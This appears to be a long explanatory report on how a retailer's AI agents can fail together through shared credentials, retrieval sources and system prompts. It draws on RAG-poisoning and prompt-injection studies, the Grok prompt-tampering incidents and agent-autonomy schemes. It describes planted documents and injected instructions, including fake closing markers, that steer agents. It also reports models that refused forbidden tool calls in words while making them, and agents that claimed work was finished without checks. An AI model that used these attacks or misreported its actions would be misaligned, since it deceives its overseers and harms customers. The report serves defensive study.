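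Nobody seems to have measured whether giving each class of agent action its own credentials makes the classes fail together less often. There is also little research on the underlying methods. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) found only two papers in its category for identity and credential delegation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that researchers lack agreed criteria for judging least privilege in agents. It recommends measuring attacks prevented alongside wrongly refused requests, delay, the burden on users, compatibility with existing login systems and whether audit records survive.

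The incidents are useful evidence of how credentials fail, but the missing number can't be calculated from them. Companies publish their failures more readily than the cases in which a narrow key blocked a bad request. Even the comparison between Okta and Zscaler concerns address restrictions and an unused token, and it involves only two companies.

The case for separate credentials therefore rests mainly on how access control works. If the payment system enforces permissions correctly, an agent can't change prices with a key that lacks that permission, whatever it attempts. This is a stronger guarantee than most measures for agents can offer, but the retailer has to confirm that its own accounts provide it. In a test environment, the retailer can try each key on jobs that belong to other classes. It should also search each agent's machine for credentials the agent was never meant to have.

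If time is short, the retailer should start by removing the ordering and pricing permissions from the payment key. This requires no new software, and a mistake would at worst interrupt refunds until someone restored the missing permission. The retailer can add a broker later, once it has enough agents to justify one and the staff to maintain it.

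## Does rotating retrieval sources reduce the risk of agents being misled together?

Separate credentials don't protect the retailer's agents from errors in what they read. Rotating sources, much as organisations rotate keys, might reduce that risk. But "rotation" can mean several arrangements, and some make agents more likely to read a bad document.

### How one document reaches several action classes

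A program divides documents into passages in advance. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, and an index stores these lists. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a refund agent looks up a rule, the embedding model converts the question into numbers too, and the retriever picks the passages whose numbers are closest, often five or ten. Some systems add a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and each passage together and reorders the passages. The language model then uses the chosen passages to answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

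None of these steps checks whether a passage is true. Last year's returns policy may match a question about returns as closely as this year's does. Two action classes that search the same store are exposed to the same error only where their questions overlap. For example, a page about price matching will reach refund, pricing and message agents, because all three look up price matching, but a page about damaged furniture may reach only refund agents.

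An attacker can widen that overlap. *UniC-RAG* (2025) describes planted texts that a retriever will pick for many unrelated questions. But many bad documents involve no attacker. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists stale documents alongside poisoned ones, and recommends lists of approved sources, labels showing where each passage came from, and checks on how recent it is.

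### What planted documents can do

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) showed in *PoisonedRAG* that an attacker can make a system give a chosen wrong answer by planting a few texts in its document store. They took 100 questions from each of three public datasets, whose stores held between 2.7 million and 8.8 million texts. For each question, they picked a wrong answer and added five texts supporting it to the store. The simulated attacker couldn't see the store's existing texts, the retriever or the language model. With Google's PaLM 2 as the language model, the system gave the chosen wrong answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions from the three datasets.

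The size of the store didn't help, because the retriever passed on only five passages and the planted texts usually took most or all of those places. The attack succeeded less often when the retriever passed on more than five.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reduced the number of planted texts needed to one per question. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary rerankers stop many of the earlier attacks. On one dataset, a reranker trained only on harmless documents cut the success rate of a PoisonedRAG attack from 73% to 35%, and that of a 2025 attack from 86% to 3%. But a new attack the researchers designed to get past rerankers succeeded 72% of the time with five planted texts, and 59% with one.

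These percentages come from questions that someone deliberately targeted, and the models are now old. They don't measure how often a company's documents contain errors. They suggest that when bad passages make up most of a model's input, the model will usually repeat them.

### Four meanings of rotation

Suppose the retailer has four sources that answer the same questions. In any four-week cycle, each source has a 2% chance of being corrupt, which here means false, outdated or tampered with. A corrupt source stays corrupt for the whole cycle, and the four go wrong independently. Refund agents and message agents could use these sources in four ways:

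- Both classes switch together, spending one week on each source.
- The classes switch on different schedules, so they never use the same source in the same week.
- Each class keeps a source of its own.
- Both classes accept an answer only if two of three sources agree on it.

| Arrangement | Both classes misled in a given week | A given class misled at some point in the cycle | Both misled at some point in the cycle |
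|---|---|---|---|
| One shared source, no rotation | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Switching together | 2% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Switching on different schedules | 0.04% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| A fixed source for each class | 0.04% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Two of three sources must agree | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.12% |

Switching together doesn't reduce the chance that both classes are misled in the same week. It also exposes them to all four sources, and the chance that at least one is corrupt is 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%. Each encounter with a corrupt source lasts one week instead of four, so the average time spent on corrupt sources doesn't change. Shorter encounters could help if the harm builds up slowly, or if a sudden change in refund decisions after a switch prompts someone to investigate, but they help little if a week is long enough to do the damage.

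Moving agents to another retrieval source leaves the corrupt one unchanged, and they can return to it later. The comparison with keys is therefore misleading, because replacing a stolen key stops the old one from working.

With different schedules, both classes are misled in the same week only if two sources are corrupt, which has a probability of 0.02², or 0.04%. But each class visits all four sources during the cycle, so one corrupt source can mislead refund agents in the first week and message agents in the second. The delay helps only if someone notices the first problem in time to prevent the second. The schedules must also be coordinated, because if each class picked a source at random every week, they would choose the same one a quarter of the time, and the chance of both being misled in a given week would rise to 0.53%.

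If each class has its own fixed source, the chance that both are misled stays at 0.04% over the whole cycle. Neither class becomes more reliable, and the chance that at least one is misled rises from 2% to almost 4%. This is the same trade-off as giving refunds and price changes separate wikis, so the value of fixed sources again depends on how much worse a double failure is than two single ones.

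Requiring agreement is the only one of the four options that makes each class less likely to be wrong. Exactly two of the three sources are corrupt with probability 3 × 0.02² × 0.98, and all three with probability 0.02³, for a total of 0.12%. This worst case assumes that corrupt sources all give the same wrong answer. Two unrelated mistakes would usually differ, leaving no majority, and the agent could then ask a person. When the vote is wrong, it misleads both classes at once, so joint errors are three times as likely as with fixed separate sources.

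The retailer could require all three sources to agree. Agents would then get a wrong answer in only 0.0008% of cycles, but they would have to stop and ask in 5.9%.

No published experiment seems to have compared these arrangements in working agents. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, mentions related ideas, including decentralised indexes and choosing sources with poisoning in mind. Researchers have worked more on comparing the passages that one search returns.

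### Reading documents separately and combining the answers

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a defence called RobustRAG. The language model answers the question from each retrieved passage separately, so a corrupt passage can't affect the answers based on other passages. A second step combines the answers and limits the influence of any one of them.

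In one version, the program counts how many answers contain each keyword. It gives the most frequent keywords to the language model, which writes the final answer without seeing the passages again. Another version adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word after reading each passage. Since no probability can exceed 1, a single passage can add at most 1 to any word's total.

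Because of these limits, Xiang and colleagues could prove for some questions that the answer would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote in one of ten passages, even if the attacker knew how the defence worked. Using two small models, they proved this for 26–38% of short-answer questions and 69–71% of multiple-choice ones. The remaining answers weren't necessarily wrong under attack. In tests with actual attacks, the system gave the attacker's chosen answer at most 15% of the time.

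The higher figure for multiple-choice questions is useful to the retailer. If refund agents can only pay a claim, refuse it or refer it to a person, a program can count the votes for each outcome instead of comparing sentences.

The method depends on useful, correct passages outnumbering corrupt ones, and the guarantee no longer holds when five of ten passages are corrupt. Many web pages may confirm a fact, but a company wiki may state the price-match deadline on only one page, so a single planted page is enough to prevent a correct majority.

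Xiang and colleagues reported that the defence reduced accuracy by at most 7 percentage points when there was no attack. But Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldRAG*, later measured losses of 5–38 points across three models and three datasets. The largest was for GPT-4o on HotpotQA, where accuracy fell from 81% to 43%. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one document, which a model can't combine if it reads each document alone. A refund decision can have the same problem if one page gives the returns period and another lists the products excluded from it. Xiang and colleagues found that reading passages in groups of three recovered a 7-point loss but weakened the guarantee.

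The defence is also slow. Yang and colleagues took 3.4 minutes to answer 100 questions without it and 25.3 minutes with it. The defence barely affected their new attack, which still succeeded 69% of the time.

Other defences are designed to keep more of the useful text. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also gets a separate answer from each document, but then looks for the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, favouring higher-ranked documents if there is a tie. The model then reads that group together. With GPT-4o mini on one dataset, accuracy without an attack was 66% with the defence, almost the same as without it. When the researchers corrupted the top-ranked document, accuracy was 60% with the defence and 31% without it. The mathematical guarantee assumes that no more than a fifth of the documents are corrupt and that the program seldom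 misses a contradiction.

*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) takes almost the opposite approach and treats close agreement as suspicious. Planted texts that support one false answer tend to resemble each other, so GuardRAG removes a tight cluster of similar passages. When five of ten passages were planted, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer 23–40% of the time with no defence, 30–37% with RobustRAG and 0–8% with GuardRAG. In a separate test on a smaller model, an attacker who knew how GuardRAG worked raised its failure rate to 23%.

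Legitimate documents can resemble each other too. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages, without any attack, the filter removed over a third of the harmless passages, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. A retailer's staff guide, help page and policy wiki are likely to paraphrase one another, so the filter could remove the rule an agent needs.

Wei and colleagues' own defence uses each passage's answer to search for further evidence, excluding the documents that suggested the answers. With five planted texts per question, made by a mixture of attack methods, it was 77% accurate on one dataset, compared with 30% for an undefended system and 29% for RobustRAG. Part of this success comes from also using what the model learned in training. GPT-4o answered 90% of that dataset's questions correctly without any documents, but only 82% with ordinary retrieval. No model learned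 the retailer's April price-match deadline in training, so the defence would probably work less well on questions about it.

Newer methods such as *RAGSentinel* (2026) and *PRA-RAG* (2026) also offer guarantees, but these too concern the passages given to the model and don't establish that those passages came from independent sources.

### When separate sources are not independent

In the four-source example, the low figures for fixed sources and for voting both depend on the sources being independent. A mirror, a regularly updated copy of another source, breaks that assumption. If two of the three voting sources are mirrors of each other, any error in one soon appears in both, and together they outvote the third. The chance of a wrong answer returns to 2%, and anyone who looks at the vote may conclude that the one correct source is faulty.

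A common publisher can have the same effect without direct copying. The retailer might check its supplier feed against a distributor's price list and a product database. If both take their costs from the supplier's catalogue, all three will change from cases to single items at about the same time. Tracing each source to its origin in the dependency register should reveal this, if the outside companies disclose where their data comes from.

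Even a modest overlap matters, as it did for two wikis updated from one memo. If a tenth of each source's errors come from a publisher that all of them use, and each source's total error rate remains 2%, the chance that a majority vote of three sources is wrong rises from 0.12% to 0.30%. Voting is still far better than relying on one source, but more than two-thirds of its remaining errors come from the publisher, and adding a fourth or fifth source that uses the same publisher wouldn't remove them.

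The calculation fits deliberate attacks even less well. An employee who can edit the wiki, the help page and the staff guide can put the same false date in all three. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a set of safety tests for agents doing practical tasks, includes a category for "multi-source trust amplification". Repetition can make a false claim more convincing to an agent even if one person wrote every copy.

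Independent publishers don't help much if all their documents go into one index. A faulty rebuild could drop the newest documents from every source, and anyone who can write to the index could add passages under any source's name. One source can also crowd out the others in the search results. If a search returns ten passages and eight come from the wiki, a defence that counts passages gives the wiki eight votes. The retailer should search each source separately and give each independent origin one vote.

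Using a different embedding model for each index seems to offer little protection from planted texts. Zou and colleagues' attack succeeded 83–100% of the time across three retrievers, because a text that closely matches a question tends to rank highly whichever model is used. Yang and colleagues likewise found that texts tuned to one reranker often worked against another.

Different embedding models may help more with missing documents. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) describes blind spots, which are relevant entries that a retriever can't reach because of where the embedding model places them. The language model gets no sign that anything is missing, so it answers from what it learned in training. If all the retailer's indexes use one embedding model, a blind spot could hide the same rule in several of them. The agent might then give the same answer from its training each time, and the vote count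 would be unanimous. RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG reduce this risk by telling the model to reply "I don't know" when a passage doesn't contain the answer. An agent should also have to cite the passage that supports each vote.

### When one source is better

Keeping several sources up to date takes time, and a legitimate change can look like an error. Suppose the retailer changes a rule every 100 days, updating one source immediately and the second two days later. For those two days, two of the three sources still give the old rule and win the vote. This delay alone makes agents wrong 2% of the time, as often as with the single unreliable source that the vote replaced.

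If each class of agent has a fixed source, the same delay makes the classes contradict each other. Message agents may promise a customer 60 days to return a sofa while refund agents still allow 30. With rotation, one customer can get different answers in successive weeks. Customers may find inconsistent answers worse than a consistent mistake, and staff will have to settle the disputes.

For rules that the retailer makes itself, there may be no independent evidence to collect. The responsible manager sets the price-match deadline, and every wiki page or staff guide is a copy of that decision. In such cases, one curated source with an owner who approves each change is usually better than four copies.

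As with the two wikis, the choice depends on how much better staff can maintain one source than several. If reviewing every change cut the error rate from 2% to 0.5%, one source would have the lower expected loss unless a double failure caused more than about 8.5 times the loss of a single one. The retailer can estimate how many errors reviewers catch by adding a few deliberate mistakes to draft changes and counting how many they find.

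The source should also be versioned, meaning each published edition has its own number and cannot be altered afterwards. Agents read the current edition and record its number with every decision. If edition 12 contains the wrong deadline, the retailer can restore edition 11, rebuild the indexes, and find every refund and message that relied on edition 12. After a month of rotation among four unversioned sources, staff would first have to work out which agents had read what.

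Versions also provide a safer form of staggering. The retailer can give a new edition to one action class two days before the others, so an error that someone finds in that time affects only one class. This suits corrections and clarifications, but a new returns deadline should reach refunds and customer messages together, because a delay would make them contradict each other.

A second source is more useful for facts that come from outside the company. Before acting on the supplier feed, pricing agents could compare it with what the retailer paid on its last invoice. That invoice comes from the same supplier, but it dates from before the change of units, so a drop from €24 to €2 a case would stand out. The retailer might hold any price change of more than 30% until a buyer has checked it, though this would delay its response to real price cuts of that size.

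## Does giving agents different system prompts make their failures less alike?

All four of the retailer's action classes still start from one base prompt. Writing a separate prompt for each looks like an easy way to make them more independent, since it needs no new accounts or documents. How much it helps depends on whether the fault is a bad edit that reaches every class at once, a sentence that all the agents misread in the same way, or an attacker's instruction that works on any agent that reads it.

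### How agents get their instructions

The retailer's engineers keep the prompt as fragments in a code repository. When a refund agent starts a case, the harness joins four fragments, which cover the company, safety rules, when to ask a person, and refunds. It then adds tool descriptions, wiki passages and the customer's message. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025) call this process prompt assembling in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*.

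A pricing agent gets the same first three fragments, which make up the base prompt, followed by one on prices. If an engineer edits the fragment on asking a person, agents in all four classes get the new instructions the next time they start. The assembled prompt can also change when nobody edits a fragment, because the harness's code selects which fragments to include.

### What happened to Grok

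xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a chatbot called Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone made an unauthorised change to the reply bot's prompt. It told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to the xAI statement that VentureBeat quotes, and Grok kept talking about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI already required code review for prompt changes, but whoever made this one had got around it, Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* reports.

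A similar edit had reached users in February. An employee added a line telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and didn't ask anyone to confirm the change. Users noticed the line and xAI removed it, according to Fortune (2025). After the May incident, xAI began publishing its prompts and tightened its review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI also set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed.

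At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI released a code update that brought abandoned instructions back into use. As a result, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

xAI looked for the cause with ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions to see what changes. Willison (2025) reproduces the findings. One line told the bot not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to keep its reply engaging. These lines led Grok to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread. In tests with polite posts, an instruction to match the user's tone might have looked harmless.

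In a letter to lawmakers that Jewish Insider obtained, xAI's head of legal affairs wrote that the model hadn't changed. The fault was in the software connecting Grok to X, so other services using the model were unaffected. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) also points to xAI's update of its public prompt days earlier, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed, but both were changes to instructions.

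### Releasing an edit to one class at a time

The retailer can limit the damage from a bad edit while keeping the same wording for every class. Like a versioned source, each assembled prompt needs its own version number, which covers any text that the code adds. Before a release, an engineer compares the complete new prompt with the old one. This comparison would probably have exposed the abandoned lines in Grok's instructions, which a review of only the newly edited fragments could have missed.

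The retailer then gives revision 42 to one action class and leaves the other three on revision 41. Suppose the new revision makes agents mishandle 2% of cases, and staff check 200 decisions before the release continues. The chance that none of the 200 contains the fault is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. If staff can recognise the fault, they will usually catch it while it affects one class instead of four. But if the fault affects only 0.2% of cases, there is a 67% chance that none of the 200 contains it.

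Some faults won't appear in the first class. The line about making reasonable assumptions worked for customer messages but caused trouble in refunds, prices and stock orders, so the retailer could have seen a week of good messages and learned nothing about refunds. Each class therefore needs its own check. For refunds, the retailer can rerun last month's cases in a test environment and have staff examine every decision that the new prompt changes.

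If a problem appears after release, the retailer should restore revision 41 before investigating. xAI says it noticed Grok's behaviour on the morning of 8 July, and the 16 hours ended at about 3 p.m. Pacific time. If "morning" also meant Pacific time, the bot ran for at least three hours after the company noticed. Rollback can't recover refunds agents have already paid, and an agent in the middle of a long task may keep the bad instructions until someone restarts it.

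Separately worded prompts are no substitute for these controls. If a manager wrongly believes that customers no longer need receipts, engineers may write that mistake into all four prompts in different words.

### Does different wording produce different mistakes?

Sharing a prompt can make mistakes on unrelated questions occur together. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested whether one model's errors on different questions tend to coincide. They did not when each answer was drawn independently, but they did when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. This suggests that agents with different jobs could fail together because they share instructions, although Ali tested benchmark questions, not agents at work.

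Older chat models were extremely sensitive to prompt wording, as *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) recounts. In 2024, Cao and colleagues found a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. Mizrahi and colleagues tested paraphrased instructions on 20 models and 39 tasks and found that rewording could change which model scored higher.

More recent models' scores can vary much less with the prompt. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 97–99% of 1,037 law-school admission questions correctly, whether they got no prompt, an expert persona or a constrained format. But the scores don't show whether a model missed the same questions each time. GPT-5, for example, missed about 12 to 15 under each prompt, and the overlap could be large or small.

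In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) provide figures that can be used to estimate the overlap. They paraphrased benchmark questions or added typos, spaces or extra text, without changing the correct answers. They then divided the variance in each model's results into a part due to differences in question difficulty and a part due to the form of the question. The second part's share of the total variance, here called Π, was as high as about half.

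If someone picks two forms of each question at random, the correlation between their failures is

ρ = 1 − Π

When Π is 0.5, the correlation is 0.5, and two prompts that each fail in 5% of cases have a co-failure ratio of 10.5. So even for a very brittle model, changing the wording would make failures only somewhat more independent.

Careful rewording probably achieves less than this, because typos and other damage to words caused much of the variation. On average across six benchmarks, the worst word damage lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 percentage points, and the worst paraphrase lowered it by 0.4. GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost 9.3 and 5.7 points respectively. Π also includes some random variation, because the researchers ran each version only once. They changed the questions rather than the system prompts, so the result is only a rough guide to the effect of changing an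 agent's system prompt.

Occasionally the prompt itself is the main source of error. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered "yes" to 98.7% of the cases in a legal classification task when the prompt included worked examples, although the correct answer was yes for only about half. With a simpler prompt and no examples, it answered yes to 45.5%. If refund agents had a prompt like the first and another group of agents had one like the second, only refunds would go wrong. But a retailer that tested its prompts would notice that refund agents approved almost everything, and could replace the faulty prompt everywhere.

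Prompts that direct a model's attention to different things have had mixed results. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tested proof checking with 12 prompts, each aimed at a different aspect of correctness. The 12 verdicts were less correlated than those from one prompt repeated 12 times, and combining them gave more accurate results. Merging the 12 prompts into one removed the advantage.

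Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, found no such gain from mixing four problem-solving strategies. The model gpt-oss-120b made up to eight attempts at each of 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems, and a weighted vote chose each answer. With the same prompt for every attempt, it solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. With three different mixtures of prompts, it solved 40, 40 and 38, well within the normal variation between runs. Nitarach argues that mixing didn't help because the attempts were already almost uncorrelated. But the formula behind that claim always gives −1/(N − 1) for N attempts, whatever the answers, so the paper doesn't establish the reason.

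### Does one injected instruction work on every prompt?

A prompt injection is text in a message or document that a model mistakes for an instruction. A supplier might hide a line in a product description telling a retailer's agents to order the maximum quantity. Many agents put markers around outside text and tell the model to ignore instructions between them. An attacker who knows the markers can add a false closing marker, so the text after it looks like part of the retailer's own prompt.

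Polymorphic prompt assembling, the defence that Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues propose, picks the markers at random for each request. Suppose an attacker knows all n pairs of markers, and an attack with a wrong guess still succeeds with probability b. The overall probability of success is then

P = 1/n + (1 − 1/n)b

With 100 pairs and b at 5%, this is 5.95%. With an unlimited number of pairs it would fall only to 5%, because random markers don't stop attacks that work without guessing them.

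In tests with 1,200 attack texts, 1.8% of attempts succeeded on GPT-3.5, 1.9% on GPT-4, 4.3% on DeepSeek-V3 and 8.2% on Llama 3.3. These models are now old, and the agent's only task was to summarise text. In a separate test on GPT-3.5, the attack success rate ranged from 21% to 95%, depending on which of five wordings was used to tell the model to ignore outside instructions. An organisation that used all five equally often would let through about 47% of attacks, more than twice as many as with the best wording alone.

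Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, generated new markers for every request instead of choosing them from a fixed list. They sent Llama 3.3 the same disguised, urgent-sounding instruction 100 times under each method. The attack succeeded 88 times with markers from the list and 38 times with new ones. On the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it succeeded 45 times with markers from the list and 38 times with new ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The attack text never changed, so the improvement on Llama may have come as much from the new markers being clearer as from their being unpredictable.

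If the retailer's four classes each followed such an instruction 38% of the time, independently of one another, all four would follow it only 2% of the time, compared with 60% if each followed it 88% of the time. But even at the 38% rate, at least one class would follow it 85% of the time, and an attacker who can send another message can try again.

Apart from the comparison of five wordings, these experiments varied only the markers in the instructions. Nobody seems to have published a test of one injection against the separately written prompts of several working action classes. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues also left it to future work to test attackers who adapt to the defence.

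### A test with two prompts

An organisation can measure how much independence a second prompt buys. The retailer might take 1,000 past refund cases for which staff have agreed on the right decision, and run each one with prompt A and prompt B on the same model. Suppose the results are:

| | Prompt B is right | Prompt B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A is right | 930 | 20 |
| Prompt A fails | 20 | 30 |

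Each prompt fails in 50 of the 1,000 cases. If the failures were independent, both would fail in 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.5 cases. They both fail in 30 cases, so the co-failure ratio is 12. Complete overlap would give a ratio of 20. Varying the prompt has added little independence, but comparing the two prompts' outputs might still be useful, since disagreement would flag the 40 cases where only one fails.

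The retailer should also run prompt A twice, because a model's answers vary even when the prompt stays the same. If the two runs of prompt A share 33 failures, rewriting the prompt has barely reduced the overlap. The ratio is also imprecise because it is based on only 30 shared failures. Its 95% range is roughly 8 to 17, so a small difference between two pairs of prompts may be due to chance.

The cases need to include situations where the wording could matter, such as unreadable receipts and missing dates. Planted instructions belong in a separate set, because ordinary cases contain too few of them to measure. The retailer should also read the 30 shared failures. If 20 of them involve unreadable receipts, a clearer rule about receipts could fix those cases under both prompts, which would help more than a third wording of the old rule.

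### What different prompts cost

Every variant needs testing, and retesting whenever the model changes. If the retailer used three versions of the base prompt in each of its four classes, it would have 12 combinations to test instead of four. At 1,000 cases each, that is 12,000 cases for every model update.

Separate copies also become inconsistent over time. If an engineer updates four prompts by hand and has a 5% chance of forgetting each one, about 19% of policy changes will leave at least one class with the old rule. Customers may then get contradictory answers, as they would from two wikis that staff update at different times.

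A missing safety rule could do more harm than an outdated policy. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in simulated jobs such as finance and human resources. Agents in each field had the same base prompt, followed by nothing, a safety reminder or encouragement to use tools. The share of runs without a forbidden tool call varied with the ending, by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and 57 for the most sensitive. Losing a safety rule may have a smaller effect by itself, because many of the requests were deliberate attempts to trick the agent and the range includes the effect of encouraging tool use.

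The retailer can avoid this problem by keeping its safety rules in one fragment, inserting it into every prompt automatically, and blocking the release of any prompt that lacks it. It should still enforce important limits through credentials, because even with the safety reminder, Cartagena and Teixeira recorded 219 cases in which a model refused a request in words while making the forbidden tool call.

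### Changing the prompt or changing the model

Agents that run on the same model keep its blind spots even when their system prompts differ. Changing the model can remove some of them, although Kim and colleagues found that different models share many errors too. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compared models' ratings of classroom transcripts with other measures of teaching, and found that changing the prompt was unlikely to correct much of the error that all the models shared.

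How much the prompt matters relative to the model depends on the task. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), prompts explained 36% of the variation in how original the responses were, and the choice of model explained 41%. For the number of ideas, prompts explained 4% and the model 51%. These figures describe differences in output, and agents whose outputs differ may still make the same mistakes.

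A second model may also be worse. When Nitarach replaced gpt-oss-120b with the smaller gpt-oss-20b, the average score fell from 39.3 to 31.0, a much larger change than any mixture of prompts produced. The retailer can check for this by adding a second model to its test. If that model fails in 80 of the 1,000 cases and shares 20 failures with the first, the co-failure ratio falls from 12 to 5, but the two models make 130 mistakes in total, compared with 100 for the two prompts on one model.

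Adding many models sometimes doesn't help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but that answer often lost the vote.

The details of a case can matter more than the prompt or the model. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent models groups of four simple, closely related tasks, with no system prompt. For the 12 best models, failing one task only weakly predicted failing the others in its group (correlation 0.09–0.20). Yet in one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same task while rarely failing the other three. These weren't typical cases, because the researchers had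 selected tasks that at least one earlier model failed. Most of the wrong answers came from misreading images. If a retailer's agents all misread a certain kind of receipt photo, asking the customer for an order number might therefore work better than rewriting the prompt.

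## What does a clean record prove when action classes share dependencies?

The retailer's action classes will still share some dependencies after it separates credentials, sources and prompts. It then has to decide whether refund agents may pay claims without a person checking each one first. The usual evidence for allowing this is a record of past decisions, and a long record without a mistake looks reassuring.

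### How published schemes decide promotion

*The Digital Apprentice* has one of the most explicit rules. It divides an agent's outputs for one skill into consecutive windows of equal size and works out what share of each window a person had to correct. If cₜ is the correction rate in the latest window, promotion requires all of the following:

- The rate has fallen, so that cₜ < cₜ₋₃, where cₜ₋₃ is the rate three windows earlier.
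- The rate is no higher than a fixed limit.
- If a validated program for scoring quality is available, a required share of the outputs in the window reaches a minimum score.
- A person authorises the promotion, and the system records this.

Demotion is automatic when the correction rate exceeds another limit or when the agent encounters cases that are too unfamiliar. To regain its autonomy, the agent must meet all the conditions again and receive a new authorisation.

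Read literally, the rule would never promote an agent that had needed no corrections, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. More seriously, as the paper acknowledges, a low correction rate may only mean that reviewers have stopped checking carefully. The paper recommends planting occasional mistakes to see whether reviewers notice. But even careful reviewers can miss a shared fault. If they check refunds against the policy wiki and the wiki gives a wrong deadline, they will approve claims that follow it, and the record will stay clean while the retailer loses money.

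*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a design that scores each agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions. The score combines accuracy, safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency. Every agent starts with read-only permission and moves up through four tiers if its score stays above the next threshold for the whole window. It moves down immediately if its safety score falls below a set minimum. If the retailer's refund agents handle 100 claims a week and someone rebuilds their index weekly, the 50-action window covers half a week and a single snapshot of the wiki.

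Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, propose levels of autonomy for coding agents, from suggesting code to deploying it unattended. An organisation would grant a level for one class of task at a time and withdraw it automatically if performance declined in live work or on a rerun of earlier tasks. An agent's report that it has finished doesn't count as evidence unless something independent, such as a test run after the last edit, supports it. Khan and K S estimate that, in 45 working sessions by one developer, 23% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended without any such check. A record that counted those episodes as successes would be clean partly because the work in them had not been checked.

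Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy by what is left for the user to do. At their five levels, from lowest to highest, the user is an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver, and an observer who can only switch the agent off. They suggest that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may work. Each certificate would apply to a specific model, prompts, tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it when any of these changed.

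Some schemes also require time to pass. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, recommends at least three, five or eight working cycles before promotion, depending on the level. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), about agents that repair computer networks, requires good results throughout a minimum period.

None of these schemes appears to give a record less weight when another action class relies on the same wiki or base prompt. AWS does limit an agent acting on another's behalf to the lower of their two tiers, but this applies when one agent hands work to another, not when both read the same page.

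*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profile for each deployed agent that records the evidence for its reliability and the changes that would void the profile. Banks often build many agents on one internal platform, and a fault there, such as a credential template with excessive permissions, would affect every agent but appear in none of their profiles. The platform would therefore have its own profile, and voiding it would also void the profiles of all the agents built on the platform. But the platform's profile covers only the limits on what agents can do, and an agent could pay refunds under the wrong deadline without exceeding those limits.

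*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a system that links each permission to the evidence behind it, and that evidence to its dependencies. When a dependency changes, the system re-examines the permissions that may be affected. A promotion policy can also require evidence from diverse sources. Both proposals would help the retailer respond to a known change or fault in a shared dependency, but neither seems to offer a way to calculate how much less a clean record proves when action classes share dependencies.

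### The rule of three

Suppose that each refund has the same probability p of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance of n correct refunds in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record can't rule out at the usual 95% confidence level, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

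p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate after 3,000 clean refunds is 0.1%. At 100 refunds a week, a 0.1% failure rate would mean about five wrong refunds a year.

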